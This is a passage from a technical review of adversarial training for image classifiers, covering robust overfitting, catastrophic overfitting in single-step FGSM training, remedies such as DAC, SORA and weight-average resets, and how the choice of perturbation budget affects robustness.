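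Bennouna and colleagues equate the data term with the overfitting seen in ordinary training. This requires a saddle point, where the first network is also the best possible network for the fixed perturbed images in D₁[θ₁]. Convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss, meet this condition, but neural networks may not. The split and the sign of the adversary shift don't depend on this condition, although a weak attack could make the measured shift negative.

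Gupta and colleagues' experiment with two copies of a network gives a rough idea of how large the adversary shift can be. On the same test images, robust accuracy was 16 points lower when the attack targeted the network itself instead of the copy. The estimate is rough because the adversary shift is a difference in loss between networks trained on separate samples.

The adversary shift also doesn't describe change over the course of training, so it can explain why a finished network does worse on new data than on its training data, but not why robust test accuracy peaks and then falls.

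### Later examples are harder to learn

Tian and Mao tested whether the examples themselves become harder to learn from during training. For a series of checkpoints in an adversarial training run, they did the following:

1. They saved the network's weights.
2. They attacked every training image and every test image against these weights, then kept the perturbed images fixed.
3. They trained a fresh network from random weights on the perturbed training images, using ordinary training.
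4. They measured its error on the perturbed test images.

The experiment trains and tests the fresh network on images perturbed against the saved network, never on images perturbed against the fresh network itself. It therefore holds the adversary fixed and changes the data.

On CIFAR-10, the fresh network's test error rose from 3.6% on examples from the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% on those from the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99% over the same checkpoints. On both datasets, the gap between the original network's robust training and test error widened over this period. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, both the rise and robust overfitting came earlier, with the fresh network's error increasing from 21.65% at the 20th checkpoint to 38.52% at the 60th. On MNIST, robust overfitting did not occur and the fresh network's error stayed low throughout.

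The error of 3.6% is about the same as an ordinary network's error on clean CIFAR-10 images, which is around 4%. So the earlier perturbations did not make the images harder to classify for a network that could train on them. One possible reason is that the attack uses the correct label, so similar perturbations within a class could even help a new network recognise that class.

Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing it reduced both the original network's robust generalisation gap and the fresh network's test error, while decreasing it raised both.

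Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training and test images as samples from the same induced distribution, but the saved network had learned only from the training images. Late in training, an attack may therefore perturb the two sets differently, and some of the fresh network's error could come from this difference. Training the fresh network on perturbed images from outside the original training set would avoid the problem.

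### How perturbations spread out

To explain the rising error, Tian and Mao looked at how much the result of an attack depends on its starting point. They add two random shifts, ρ and ρ′, to an image x and run the attack from both points. The local dispersion is the expected squared distance between the results:

$$\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|Q_t(x+\rho)-Q_t(x+\rho')\big\|^2$$

Q_t is the attack against θ_t, limited to the perturbation budget around x. If both starts lead to nearly the same perturbed image, the dispersion is small, and a fresh network that has learned one of these images should also do well on the other.

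Let Γ_t be the average dispersion over the data. With m training examples in d dimensions, a budget ε and a probability of at least 1 − τ, the fresh network's generalisation gap in loss satisfies

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{2K}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sqrt{\Gamma_t}+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon\Big)+\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\tau)}{2}}+1\Big)$$

where K limits how fast the loss changes with the input and B is the largest possible loss. Greater dispersion raises the upper limit. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the measured dispersion increased during training along with the fresh network's test error.

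The bound is too loose to predict the size of this increase. Two results of an attack can differ by at most 2ε in each coordinate, so the square root of Γ_t lies between 0 and 2√d ε. If everything else stays fixed, dispersion can change the bound by at most a factor of three, whereas the fresh network's error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold.

Tian and Mao found that the perturbed images moved closer to the originals over time, while the directions of the perturbations spread out. The rising error therefore doesn't come from larger perturbations. They suggest that the network's decision boundary becomes more irregular as it memorises perturbed images. Against a linear classifier, the most effective perturbations all point the same way, but near an irregular boundary the most effective direction can change over a short distance.

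Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, offers another explanation for robust overfitting in PGD training, based on PGD's sign function. A gradient of +0.001 moves a pixel value up by a full step, while −0.001 moves it down by a full step, so a tiny difference in the gradient can produce a large difference in the perturbation. Tian also allows for several causes, because remedies have so far lowered robust test error by only a few percentage points.

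### Curvature after a drop in the learning rate

When the learning rate drops, robust test accuracy often jumps and then declines. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) offers an explanation for both changes and derives upper bounds on adversarial loss for different stages of training. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026.

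Each update uses a small random batch of images, so the weights fluctuate as they move. Xu and Zhang model the possible weights at a given moment as a cloud with a normal distribution. Its centre and spread change with the learning rate, the noise in the updates and the curvature of the loss. The upper limit on expected adversarial loss includes the terms

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\ln\det\Sigma$$

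where H is the matrix of curvatures of the adversarial training loss, Σ describes the spread of the cloud, and β is a positive constant. The first term grows when the cloud is wide in directions where the loss curves steeply. The second grows when the cloud becomes very narrow.

An illustration with a single direction shows how the first term can fall and then rise:

- With a curvature of 10 and a variance of 0.04, the term is 0.2.
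- If a drop in the learning rate reduces the variance to 0.004, the term falls to 0.02.
- If the curvature then rises to 150, the term rises to 0.3, even though the cloud is still narrow.

Xu and Zhang estimated curvature and gradient noise at each epoch and found that curvature kept increasing. They attribute the early jump in robust accuracy to the narrower cloud and the later decline to the rising curvature.

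This gives the learning rate a specific role, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing adversarial examples. Xu and Zhang's curvature estimate ignores how the worst perturbation shifts with the weights. Their analysis also assumes that a quadratic function approximates the loss near the centre of the cloud, and it again gives only an upper limit.

Adversarial weight perturbation reduces the robust generalisation gap, and the same analysis suggests that this is because it lowers the largest curvatures. Xu and Zhang's measurements suggest that it may lower them too much, making the training loss harder to reduce.

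### Less certain examples

If adversarial examples generated late in training are harmful, changing them might help. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) compared a network at its best point in training with the same network at the end. The final network was much more confident about adversarial examples made from its training images, and its predictions differed more between training and test examples.

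They measure this confidence with adversarial certainty, the variance of a network's raw class scores on its own adversarial examples, averaged over the images. Scores of 6, 0 and 0 have a variance of 8, while scores of 3, 2 and 1 have a variance of about 0.67. Their method, called DAC, makes two changes to the weights at each update:

$$\theta_{t+0.5}=\theta_t-\lambda\nabla_\theta C(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_{t+0.5}-\eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta_{t+0.5})$$

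Here C is adversarial certainty, λ is the size of the first step, and L_rob is the loss on adversarial examples. The first step reduces certainty, and the second trains on new adversarial examples made against the adjusted weights. DAC runs throughout training, although the overconfidence it targets is greatest late in the run.

Zhang and colleagues used PGD-10 for training at a budget of 8/255. The table shows the robust accuracy of the final networks.

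| Data and network | PGD-20, without DAC | PGD-20, with DAC | AutoAttack, without DAC | AutoAttack, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 41.51% | 45.55% | 39.66% | 42.78% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 47.25% | 52.02% | 45.84% | 49.75% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 42.25% | 45.86% | 39.52% | 40.68% |
| SVHN, wide network | 46.81% | 60.42% | 41.71% | 42.33% |

On CIFAR-10, DAC raised final robust accuracy by 3 to 4 points under AutoAttack. The wide network still showed robust overfitting, losing 3.6 points between its best and final weights, compared with 6.1 points without DAC. On SVHN, the wide network gained almost 14 points under PGD-20 but less than one point under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent improvement came from PGD-20 failing to find adversarial perturbations.

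Lowering certainty further does not always help. Zhang and colleagues trained an overfitted network for one more pass with different values of λ. Robust test accuracy improved up to λ = 1.3 and then declined, while certainty kept falling. When they started from the best weights instead, the gains were smaller, but accuracy did not decline up to λ = 2.

Certainty may also be a symptom of overfitting. Doubling all of a network's class scores makes its adversarial certainty four times as large on the same examples but leaves every decision unchanged, so certainty alone can't determine how robust a network is. Adversarial weight perturbation also lowered certainty, although it isn't designed to. Adding DAC to weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training from 48.75% to 49.80%, a smaller gain than DAC gave on its own.

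### Cause or side effect

Changes in the adversarial examples aren't enough to cause robust overfitting, since the examples also change during training on MNIST, where Tian and Mao found none. Bennouna and colleagues propose a training method that gives more weight to some adversarial examples but still generates them against the current network. When they repeated Rice and colleagues' experiments, the method largely avoided robust overfitting. This suggests that a network can stay robust as the examples change if it doesn't fit its training sample too closely.

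Tian and Mao conclude that the growing difficulty of the examples contributes to robust overfitting, but their experiments show only that the two rise together, so they may have a common cause. In the usual CIFAR-10 schedule, the learning rate drops after 100 passes, between the checkpoints where they measured the large rise in error. The drop lets the network fit its training images more closely. This could lower robust test accuracy and, separately, make the decision boundary more irregular and the examples harder. The weight decay experiments have the same problem, because weight decay affects both how closely the network fits its training data and which examples the attack finds.

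Harder examples could also cause memorisation. In the artificial setting of Li and Li, the network memorises noise only after the attack has begun to remove the signal, so the change in the examples comes first. In Tian and Mao's explanation for real images, memorisation makes the boundary irregular, which makes the examples harder. Both effects could occur in the same run and reinforce each other.

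The remedies don't show which comes first either. Delayed training removes the early examples but also shortens adversarial training. DAC changes the late examples by changing the weights, so its benefit could come from the changed examples or from the changed weights.

Freezing the attack just before the learning rate drops would stop the examples from changing, but the network could then lose robustness because training would no longer cover its new weak points. A more informative experiment would keep attacking the current network. It would compare runs with the same learning rate and fit to the training data, but with examples that differ in how hard they are for a fresh network.

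## Training on a weak attack and testing with a strong one

A network can remain vulnerable even when it is trained on fresh attacks against its current weights at every update, because those attacks may miss the worst perturbations. The risk is greatest with single-step attacks such as FGSM. PGD takes several times as much compute, so researchers have kept trying to make single-step attacks work.

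### How one long step can miss

Suppose that an attacker can move an image along only one direction, by a distance d between −1 and 1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the network is right as long as the margin is positive. Let the margin be

$$m(d)=0.5+4d+4d^2$$

At the unperturbed image, the margin is 0.5 and its slope is 4, so moving in the negative direction lowers it. FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in one step and lands at d = −1, where the margin is 0.5 − 4 + 4 = 0.5, the same as before the attack, so the image is still classified correctly. PGD with steps of 0.25 first reaches d = −0.25, where the margin is −0.25 and the image is already misclassified. Its second step reaches d = −0.5, where the margin is at its minimum of −0.5. The image is misclassified everywhere between about d = −0.85 and d = −0.15, but FGSM's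 single step passes over this range.

This can't happen with a linear model. If the margin were 0.5 + 4d, its slope would be 4 everywhere, so it would fall steadily to −3.5 at d = −1. If the label is still correct at the edge of the budget, it is therefore correct at every point on the way there. The same is true of each pixel in a full image, so FGSM can miss a harmful perturbation only if the slope changes within the budget.

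A network shows gradient masking when its gradients mislead or stall an attack, so the attack fails even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget. In the example, the gradient gives FGSM the right direction but not the right distance. Masking also occurs when very large class scores make the gradients vanish. A more thorough search or a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack can expose the problem.

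### Collapse within one epoch

Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks in a network trained on a single-step attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tested it with PGD-20. Its robust accuracy was 44.36% after the 20th epoch (pass through the data) and 0% after the 21st. The robust accuracy of a network trained with PGD-10 fell more slowly, from 47.43% after 30 epochs to 31.71% after 200. This slower decline is robust overfitting, in which the training attack still finds harmful perturbations on new images. In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack stops finding them, so the loss of robustness does not show up in the training loss.

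A log with one entry per epoch shows only the states before and after such a collapse. For a closer look, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved a pair of checkpoints every 100 batches. An epoch has about 380 batches. Each pair consisted of the current weights w and their weight average w̄, an exponential moving average that changes after every batch:

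$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

The average moves slowly. If the weights jumped to new values and stayed there, the average would move only about 5% of the way toward them in the next 100 batches.

The collapse happened between the 19th and 21st epochs in all three of Pan's runs. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse in one run with the next checkpoint, 100 batches later. The last row gives the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

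| | Weights before | Weights after | Weight average during the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Clean accuracy therefore rose while robustness disappeared. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that robust accuracy dropped in only 75 batches. The cosine gave some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. None of the once-per-epoch statistics that Pan tried reliably predicted the drop.

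Before testing the averaged weights, Pan had to recompute the statistics that the network's normalisation layers use to rescale internal values. With the old statistics, the averaged network did no better than chance.

During the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3, which takes three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while PGD-10 fooled the network on most images. Someone who monitored training with PGD-3 would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust. Three steps of this size can move an image at most 6/255 from its starting point, so PGD-3 is limited in reach as well as in the number of steps.

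The images became vulnerable at different times. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those that were robust at first lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller margins at the start (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). In a second, independently trained network, the images lost their robustness in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

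### A flat path for the training loss

Pan then asked why training doesn't correct the change. For each of 12 pairs of checkpoints, half from before the collapse and half from after it, Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Pan made new FGSM examples at each point along the line and computed the training loss. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path, and the collapsed weights had no lower loss than the average. On the six post-collapse paths, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. Most of the drop came beyond α = 0.6.

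Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, so it does little to bring them back if the loss is nearly flat between the robust and the collapsed weights. Pan concludes that random noise in the updates makes the weights drift out of the robust region, and that the averaged weights resist this drift because the noise cancels out.

The flat path supports the first part of this argument, but it shows only the loss under FGSM. Accuracy under PGD-10 falls steeply along the same path, so the loss under PGD-10 would presumably rise. The training loss stays flat because FGSM, the training attack, doesn't find the harmful perturbations.

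The evidence for random drift is weaker. Pan assumes that the drift has no persistent direction but acknowledges that this is false for plain FGSM training, which produced the paired checkpoints. The argument also has a mathematical problem. If random steps accumulate, the weights and their average both move away from the start, though the average moves more slowly. Pan instead has the average's displacement shrinking as the number of updates grows.

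Other training runs also suggest that averaging the weights delays collapse rather than preventing it. Pan examined the published logs of the FastAT benchmark, which compares fast training methods. In four of the 11 cases where the current weights collapsed on CIFAR-10, the average collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, it had not collapsed when training ended. On CIFAR-100, the average eventually collapsed in all nine cases.

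### Resetting the weights to their average

Even a delay can be useful if training resets to the averaged weights in time. After each epoch, Pan's method measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 images held out from training. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with their average and continues training. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

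The largest dip in 600 epochs of healthy training was 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse was 9.6, so the threshold of 8 lies between them. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered a reset right after the first abnormal epoch, and the network finished with 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the same run continued for another epoch before the reset. By then the average had begun to deteriorate, and the network finished with 7.94%.

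The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, which still reached only 38.34%. Pan therefore combined the reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this method without resets collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.67%. None of the four runs with resets collapsed.

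The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the method with resets and for two methods from the benchmark. LIET is an earlier single-step method by Pan and others. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
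| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

These figures provide little evidence about the reset itself, because it was active in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. Pan reports three resets for that run in the text but four in a table. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those results come from the underlying method alone. Pan also tuned that method separately for each dataset, which could account for part of its lead of about half a point over LIET.

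The experiments on a single run are better evidence. Besides comparing thresholds, Pan reset the weights at a fixed epoch, regardless of validation accuracy, and the network finished with 49.99% accuracy. Returning to the average can therefore stop a collapse, at least in this run. How often it would do so is uncertain because, as Pan notes, four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. In one failed run without resets, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% on the validation images while accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6% on the test images. A reset that depends on validation accuracy would have missed this failure.

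The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also co-wrote the benchmark that supplies the comparison figures. Replication by another group would help show how reliable the reset is.

### What the perturbations turn into

Li and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2020, based on the strength of the training attack. They define a strength gap between the worst perturbation and the perturbation δ_A that attack A finds:

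$$G=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x+\delta_A,y)$$

If the loss in the one-direction example were the negative margin, it would be 0.5 at the worst point and −0.5 at the FGSM point, giving a gap of 1. Since nobody can compute the true maximum for a neural network, Li and colleagues used PGD-10 instead. The gap for FGSM stayed small for 20 epochs, then jumped in the same epoch as the collapse.

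In this account, training itself pushes the weights towards collapse, because an update can lower the training loss by weakening the attack as well as by making the network more robust. Nothing in ordinary FGSM training strengthens the attack in response. To test this, Li and colleagues made FGSM's step size and starting perturbation trainable and adjusted them to increase the loss. This largely prevented the drop in robustness. Networks trained with a more elaborate version, which also perturbs their internal layers, reached 49.30% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.43% for PGD-10 training, and each epoch took less than a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues tested these networks with PGD-20 and another gradient-based attack, but didn't report results for AutoAttack.

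They also blame weak perturbations for the slower decline in PGD training. This explanation fits the evidence less well, because Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting when they used PGD-10 for both training and testing. A weak training attack can't explain why the same attack succeeds more often on new images than on the training images.

Li and colleagues describe FGSM perturbations after the collapse as little better than random noise. They applied perturbations made against the FGSM-trained network to a separate network trained with PGD-10. From the 21st epoch on, these perturbations did about as much damage as random noise.

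Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue instead that the perturbations contain information about the correct class. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training data that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal that label. A network that learns to read the label from the perturbation can classify FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust.

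To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the perturbation directions within each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class average. They used FGSM with a random start and a budget of 16/255, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those at 8/255. Final accuracy under PGD-10 was 0% without the penalty and 33.99% with it. Training with the penalty stayed stable, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76%.

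A backdoor is still possible despite the noise test of Li and colleagues, because a pattern that only the collapsed network has learned to recognize would act like noise on a separately trained network. But the evidence for a backdoor is indirect, since the penalty could work simply by making the perturbations more varied. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbation directions from different classes overlapped completely after the collapse, although they were distinct in a stable network. On CIFAR-10 test images, the collapsed network correctly classified 76.62% of FGSM examples, compared with 83.16% of images with only the random starting noise. A universal class signal should have made the FGSM examples easier to classify than the noisy images, so any such signal may be weak or work mainly on the training images.

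Pan also disagrees with Zhao and colleagues about where in the network the change takes place. Zhao and colleagues found individual weights far from their layer's average and prevented the collapse in all three runs by penalising these outliers. In Pan's network, the change was spread widely. Restoring the blocks of weights that had changed most, about a fifth of the total, raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Both findings could hold if the outliers are scattered across many layers, but the studies also used different budgets and versions of FGSM. Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch restored much of its robustness, but the collapse tended to return.

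### Changing the length of the step

In *SORA* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues trace the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was low at 2/255 but high again at 6/255, so the network had learned to resist only perturbations of certain lengths. This resembles the one-direction example, where the harmful points lie between the image and the end of the step.

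Their remedy, SORA, estimates how far the step should go. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the start of the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the end. SORA computes

$$r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\!\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\Big)$$

r measures how much of the initial slope remains after the step. In a linear model the slope doesn't change, so r is 1 and SORA takes the longest allowed step. In the one-direction example, the slope at d = −1 is the exact opposite of the slope at the image, so r is −1. With α₀ equal to the full step of 1, the formula gives a length of 0.5, and a step of that length reaches the worst point.

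For a real network, the formula relies on a quadratic approximation. SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches to avoid extra gradient computations. It then draws a random step length between 0 and α* for each pixel value. The cosine between g and g′ also serves as a warning signal, since on CIFAR-10 it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

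Teymourian and colleagues found that SORA helped most on PathMNIST, a medical dataset of tissue images. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while plain FGSM and two improved single-step methods stayed below 2%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, SORA reached 18.56%, compared with 17.18% for the better of those two methods. Using a fixed step length on PathMNIST reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

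On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest allowed step almost throughout training, so adapting the step length can't have been the main reason for its stability there. Its steps can also be twice as long as the test budget, and they are added to a random start. Some of the benefit may therefore come from larger training perturbations rather than a better search within the budget.

SORA raises two difficulties for Pan's account. First, it avoids the collapse by changing only the attack, whereas Pan argues that fixes to the attack don't address the underlying cause. If Pan's flat path exists only because FGSM misses the harmful points, a better attack would remove the flatness, and the two accounts would describe the same failure. Second, clean accuracy rose in Pan's collapse, but Teymourian and colleagues report clean accuracies of only 36.54% on PathMNIST and 15.98% on ImageNet-100 for plain FGSM,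 with almost no robustness on either. Failed FGSM training therefore doesn't always come with high clean accuracy.

### Fast methods compared with PGD training

The FastAT benchmark compares more than twenty fast methods with PGD training. Pan and Yao trained each method three times for 100 epochs, with the same network for each dataset and no extra data. They evaluated the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10. The table shows some of the average results on CIFAR-10.

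| Method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.12% | 48.64% | 1,824 s |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 2,121 s |
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |

The fast methods use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it. Under AutoAttack, LIET scores half a point below that version and almost 6 points above plain PGD training. It takes 37% as long as PGD training. Plain FGSM keeps some robustness because the benchmark uses averaged weights and selects a checkpoint from before any complete collapse.

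The choice of test attack can change the ranking of training methods. LIET is 1.8 points ahead of weight-averaged PGD training under PGD-50 but behind it under AutoAttack. SSAT, which tries several step lengths along the FGSM direction, is 13 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. Its accuracy falls by less than one point between PGD-10 and PGD-50, so adding more steps to the same attack would not have revealed the weakness.

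A method that does well on CIFAR-10 can do much worse on harder datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs across a whole batch, is within half a point of weight-averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training, and on Tiny-ImageNet it falls almost 10 points short. LIET stays close to PGD training on both harder datasets.

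*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), from another laboratory, reports similar results on CIFAR-10. PGD training took 2.34 hours and reached 48.33% accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI, a single-step method that starts from perturbations saved in earlier epochs, took 0.89 hours and reached 48.41%. TRADES, a multi-step method, took 3.5 hours and reached 50.16%.

You and Lee also tested SSAT, which they call FGSM-CKPT. Its accuracy was 37.42% under PGD-50 with ten random restarts and 37.22% under AutoAttack. This gap of 0.2 percentage points is much smaller than the one in the FastAT benchmark, perhaps because of the restarts or the different training settings.

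The loss proposed by You and Lee is never smaller than the usual adversarial loss for a given perturbation. It raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91% when the network was trained with PGD, but lowered it from 43.34% to 38.48% when the network was trained with FGSM with a random start. They suggest that the weaker attack, FGSM, often produces misleading examples, and that smoothing the network's output around them doesn't help.

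### Starting from a robust network

FGSM is much more stable when used to fine-tune a network that is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took image transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets with either FGSM or PGD-7. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, FGSM never caused catastrophic overfitting.

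Fine-tuning the Swin transformer with FGSM instead of PGD lowered its average accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, but took about a quarter of the time. The difference was also small under AutoAttack, which Zhao and Bagchi ran on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. At 8/255, the networks averaged 25.9% with FGSM and 26.4% with PGD on photographs of dogs, and 41.1% and 41.5% on photographs of flowers.

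FGSM's stability depends on the budget and on how much of the network fine-tuning can change. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday object images, FGSM began to overfit at 12/255 when fine-tuning adjusted every weight. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was 10 points lower than PGD's. Training only the network's bias terms kept FGSM stable up to 16/255, and training only the final classification layer kept it stable up to 32/255, the largest budget tested.

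Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights prevents the collapse by restricting how far the network's internal features can move. This is plausible because fixed features limit how the network can distort the loss around an image. But their comparison with training from scratch used a ResNet-50 rather than a transformer, so the architecture could account for some of the difference. Methods designed to prevent the collapse did not improve robust accuracy in fine-tuning. On Caltech256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and FGSM with a penalty that aligns nearby gradients both averaged 53.68% robust accuracy, and the penalty increased training time by 51%.

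A weak training attack can reduce robustness even without a collapse. When Zhao and Bagchi trained only the final layer at a budget of 32/255, accuracy stayed stable throughout fine-tuning, but the FGSM-trained network was only about half as robust as the PGD-trained one. FGSM and PGD perturbations differed more in direction at this budget than at smaller ones, and the FGSM perturbations raised the loss less.

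## Testing with larger or smaller perturbations than those in training

An attacker may use a larger or smaller perturbation budget than the one used in training, however thoroughly the attack searches. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a given network's worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the test budget grows. But training with the largest budget doesn't necessarily produce the best network for every smaller test budget, because the training budget also affects which features the network learns to rely on.

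### Two features and two budgets

Suppose that each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. Feature 1 has size 1, and its sign matches the label for 80% of inputs. Feature 2 has a size of only 0.2, but its sign always matches. A classifier gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of k, adds them up, and predicts the sign of the sum. An attacker with budget ε can shift each feature by ε against the label. The margin, which is positive when the prediction is right, is then

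$$m=\pm 1+0.2k-\varepsilon(1+k)$$

where the first term is +1 if feature 1 has the right sign and −1 if it has the wrong one.

At a budget of 0.1, the inputs with the wrong sign on feature 1 have a margin of 0.1k − 1.1, so the classifier is robust on every input only if k is above 11. At a budget of 0.3, the attacker can turn feature 2 from 0.2 into −0.1, so any weight on it helps the attacker. The inputs with the right sign on feature 1 have a margin of 0.7 − 0.1k, which is positive only if k is below 7. The attacker can make the classifier misclassify the remaining 20% whatever the value of k. The table compares one value of k from each range.

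| Weight on feature 2 | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 12 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| k = 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

No single k is best at both budgets, so training that finds the best classifier for one budget can't find the best for the other. A more flexible classifier doesn't solve the problem. To be robust on every input at 0.1, it has to label (1, −0.1) as negative, because an attacker can move the negative input (1, −0.2) there. But at 0.3, an attacker can move the positive input (1, 0.2) to the same point, where the classifier will mislabel it.

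Training slightly above the test budget does no harm in this example. Full robustness at 0.15 requires k above 23, which is also enough at 0.1. The requirements conflict only when the training budget exceeds about 0.27.

### Training above the test budget

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks at budgets of up to 12/255 and tested each with PGD-20 at a range of budgets. For a ResNet-18, the best training budget was larger than the test budget in every case they list. Training at 2/255 worked best against attacks of 1/255, 4/255 against 2/255, 5/255 against 3/255, 8/255 against 4/255, 9/255 against 5/255, and 11/255 against 6/255.

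The table shows robust accuracy for four of the training budgets.

| Network and test budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 2/255 | 77.85% | 79.08% | 76.69% | 71.01% |
| ResNet-18, 4/255 | 56.39% | 65.46% | 68.50% | 65.20% |
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 19.37% | 36.20% | 48.77% | 52.53% |
| Wide network, 2/255 | 81.77% | 82.67% | 79.19% | 71.20% |
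| Wide network, 4/255 | 62.12% | 70.87% | 71.81% | 66.20% |
| Wide network, 8/255 | 22.08% | 41.20% | 53.72% | 54.67% |

Against attacks of 4/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 did 3 points better than the one trained at 4/255. The ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 did not have this advantage. It was furthest behind at a test budget of 2/255, where it did 8 points worse than the best ResNet-18. The corresponding gap for the wide network was 11.5 points. At a test budget of 8/255, training at 12/255 did best, but a larger training budget might have done better.

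Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training budget above the expected attack budget until accuracy on validation data starts to fall, then keeping the last network before the decline. This requires a separate training run for each budget and a rough idea of how large the attacks will be.

A likely reason overdesigning helps is the robust generalisation gap. A network trained at 4/255 may resist perturbations of that size around its training images but only smaller ones around new images. Training with larger perturbations leaves some margin for this loss.

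Part of the harm from very large training budgets could be a loss of accuracy on clean images. Sridhar and colleagues report that their networks had similar clean accuracies, mostly around 85%. If that were true of the ResNet-18 trained at 12/255, its accuracy would fall 14 points between clean images and attacks of 2/255, but only 6 points between 2/255 and 4/255. Accuracy usually falls more slowly at first, so this network's clean accuracy may have been well below 85%.

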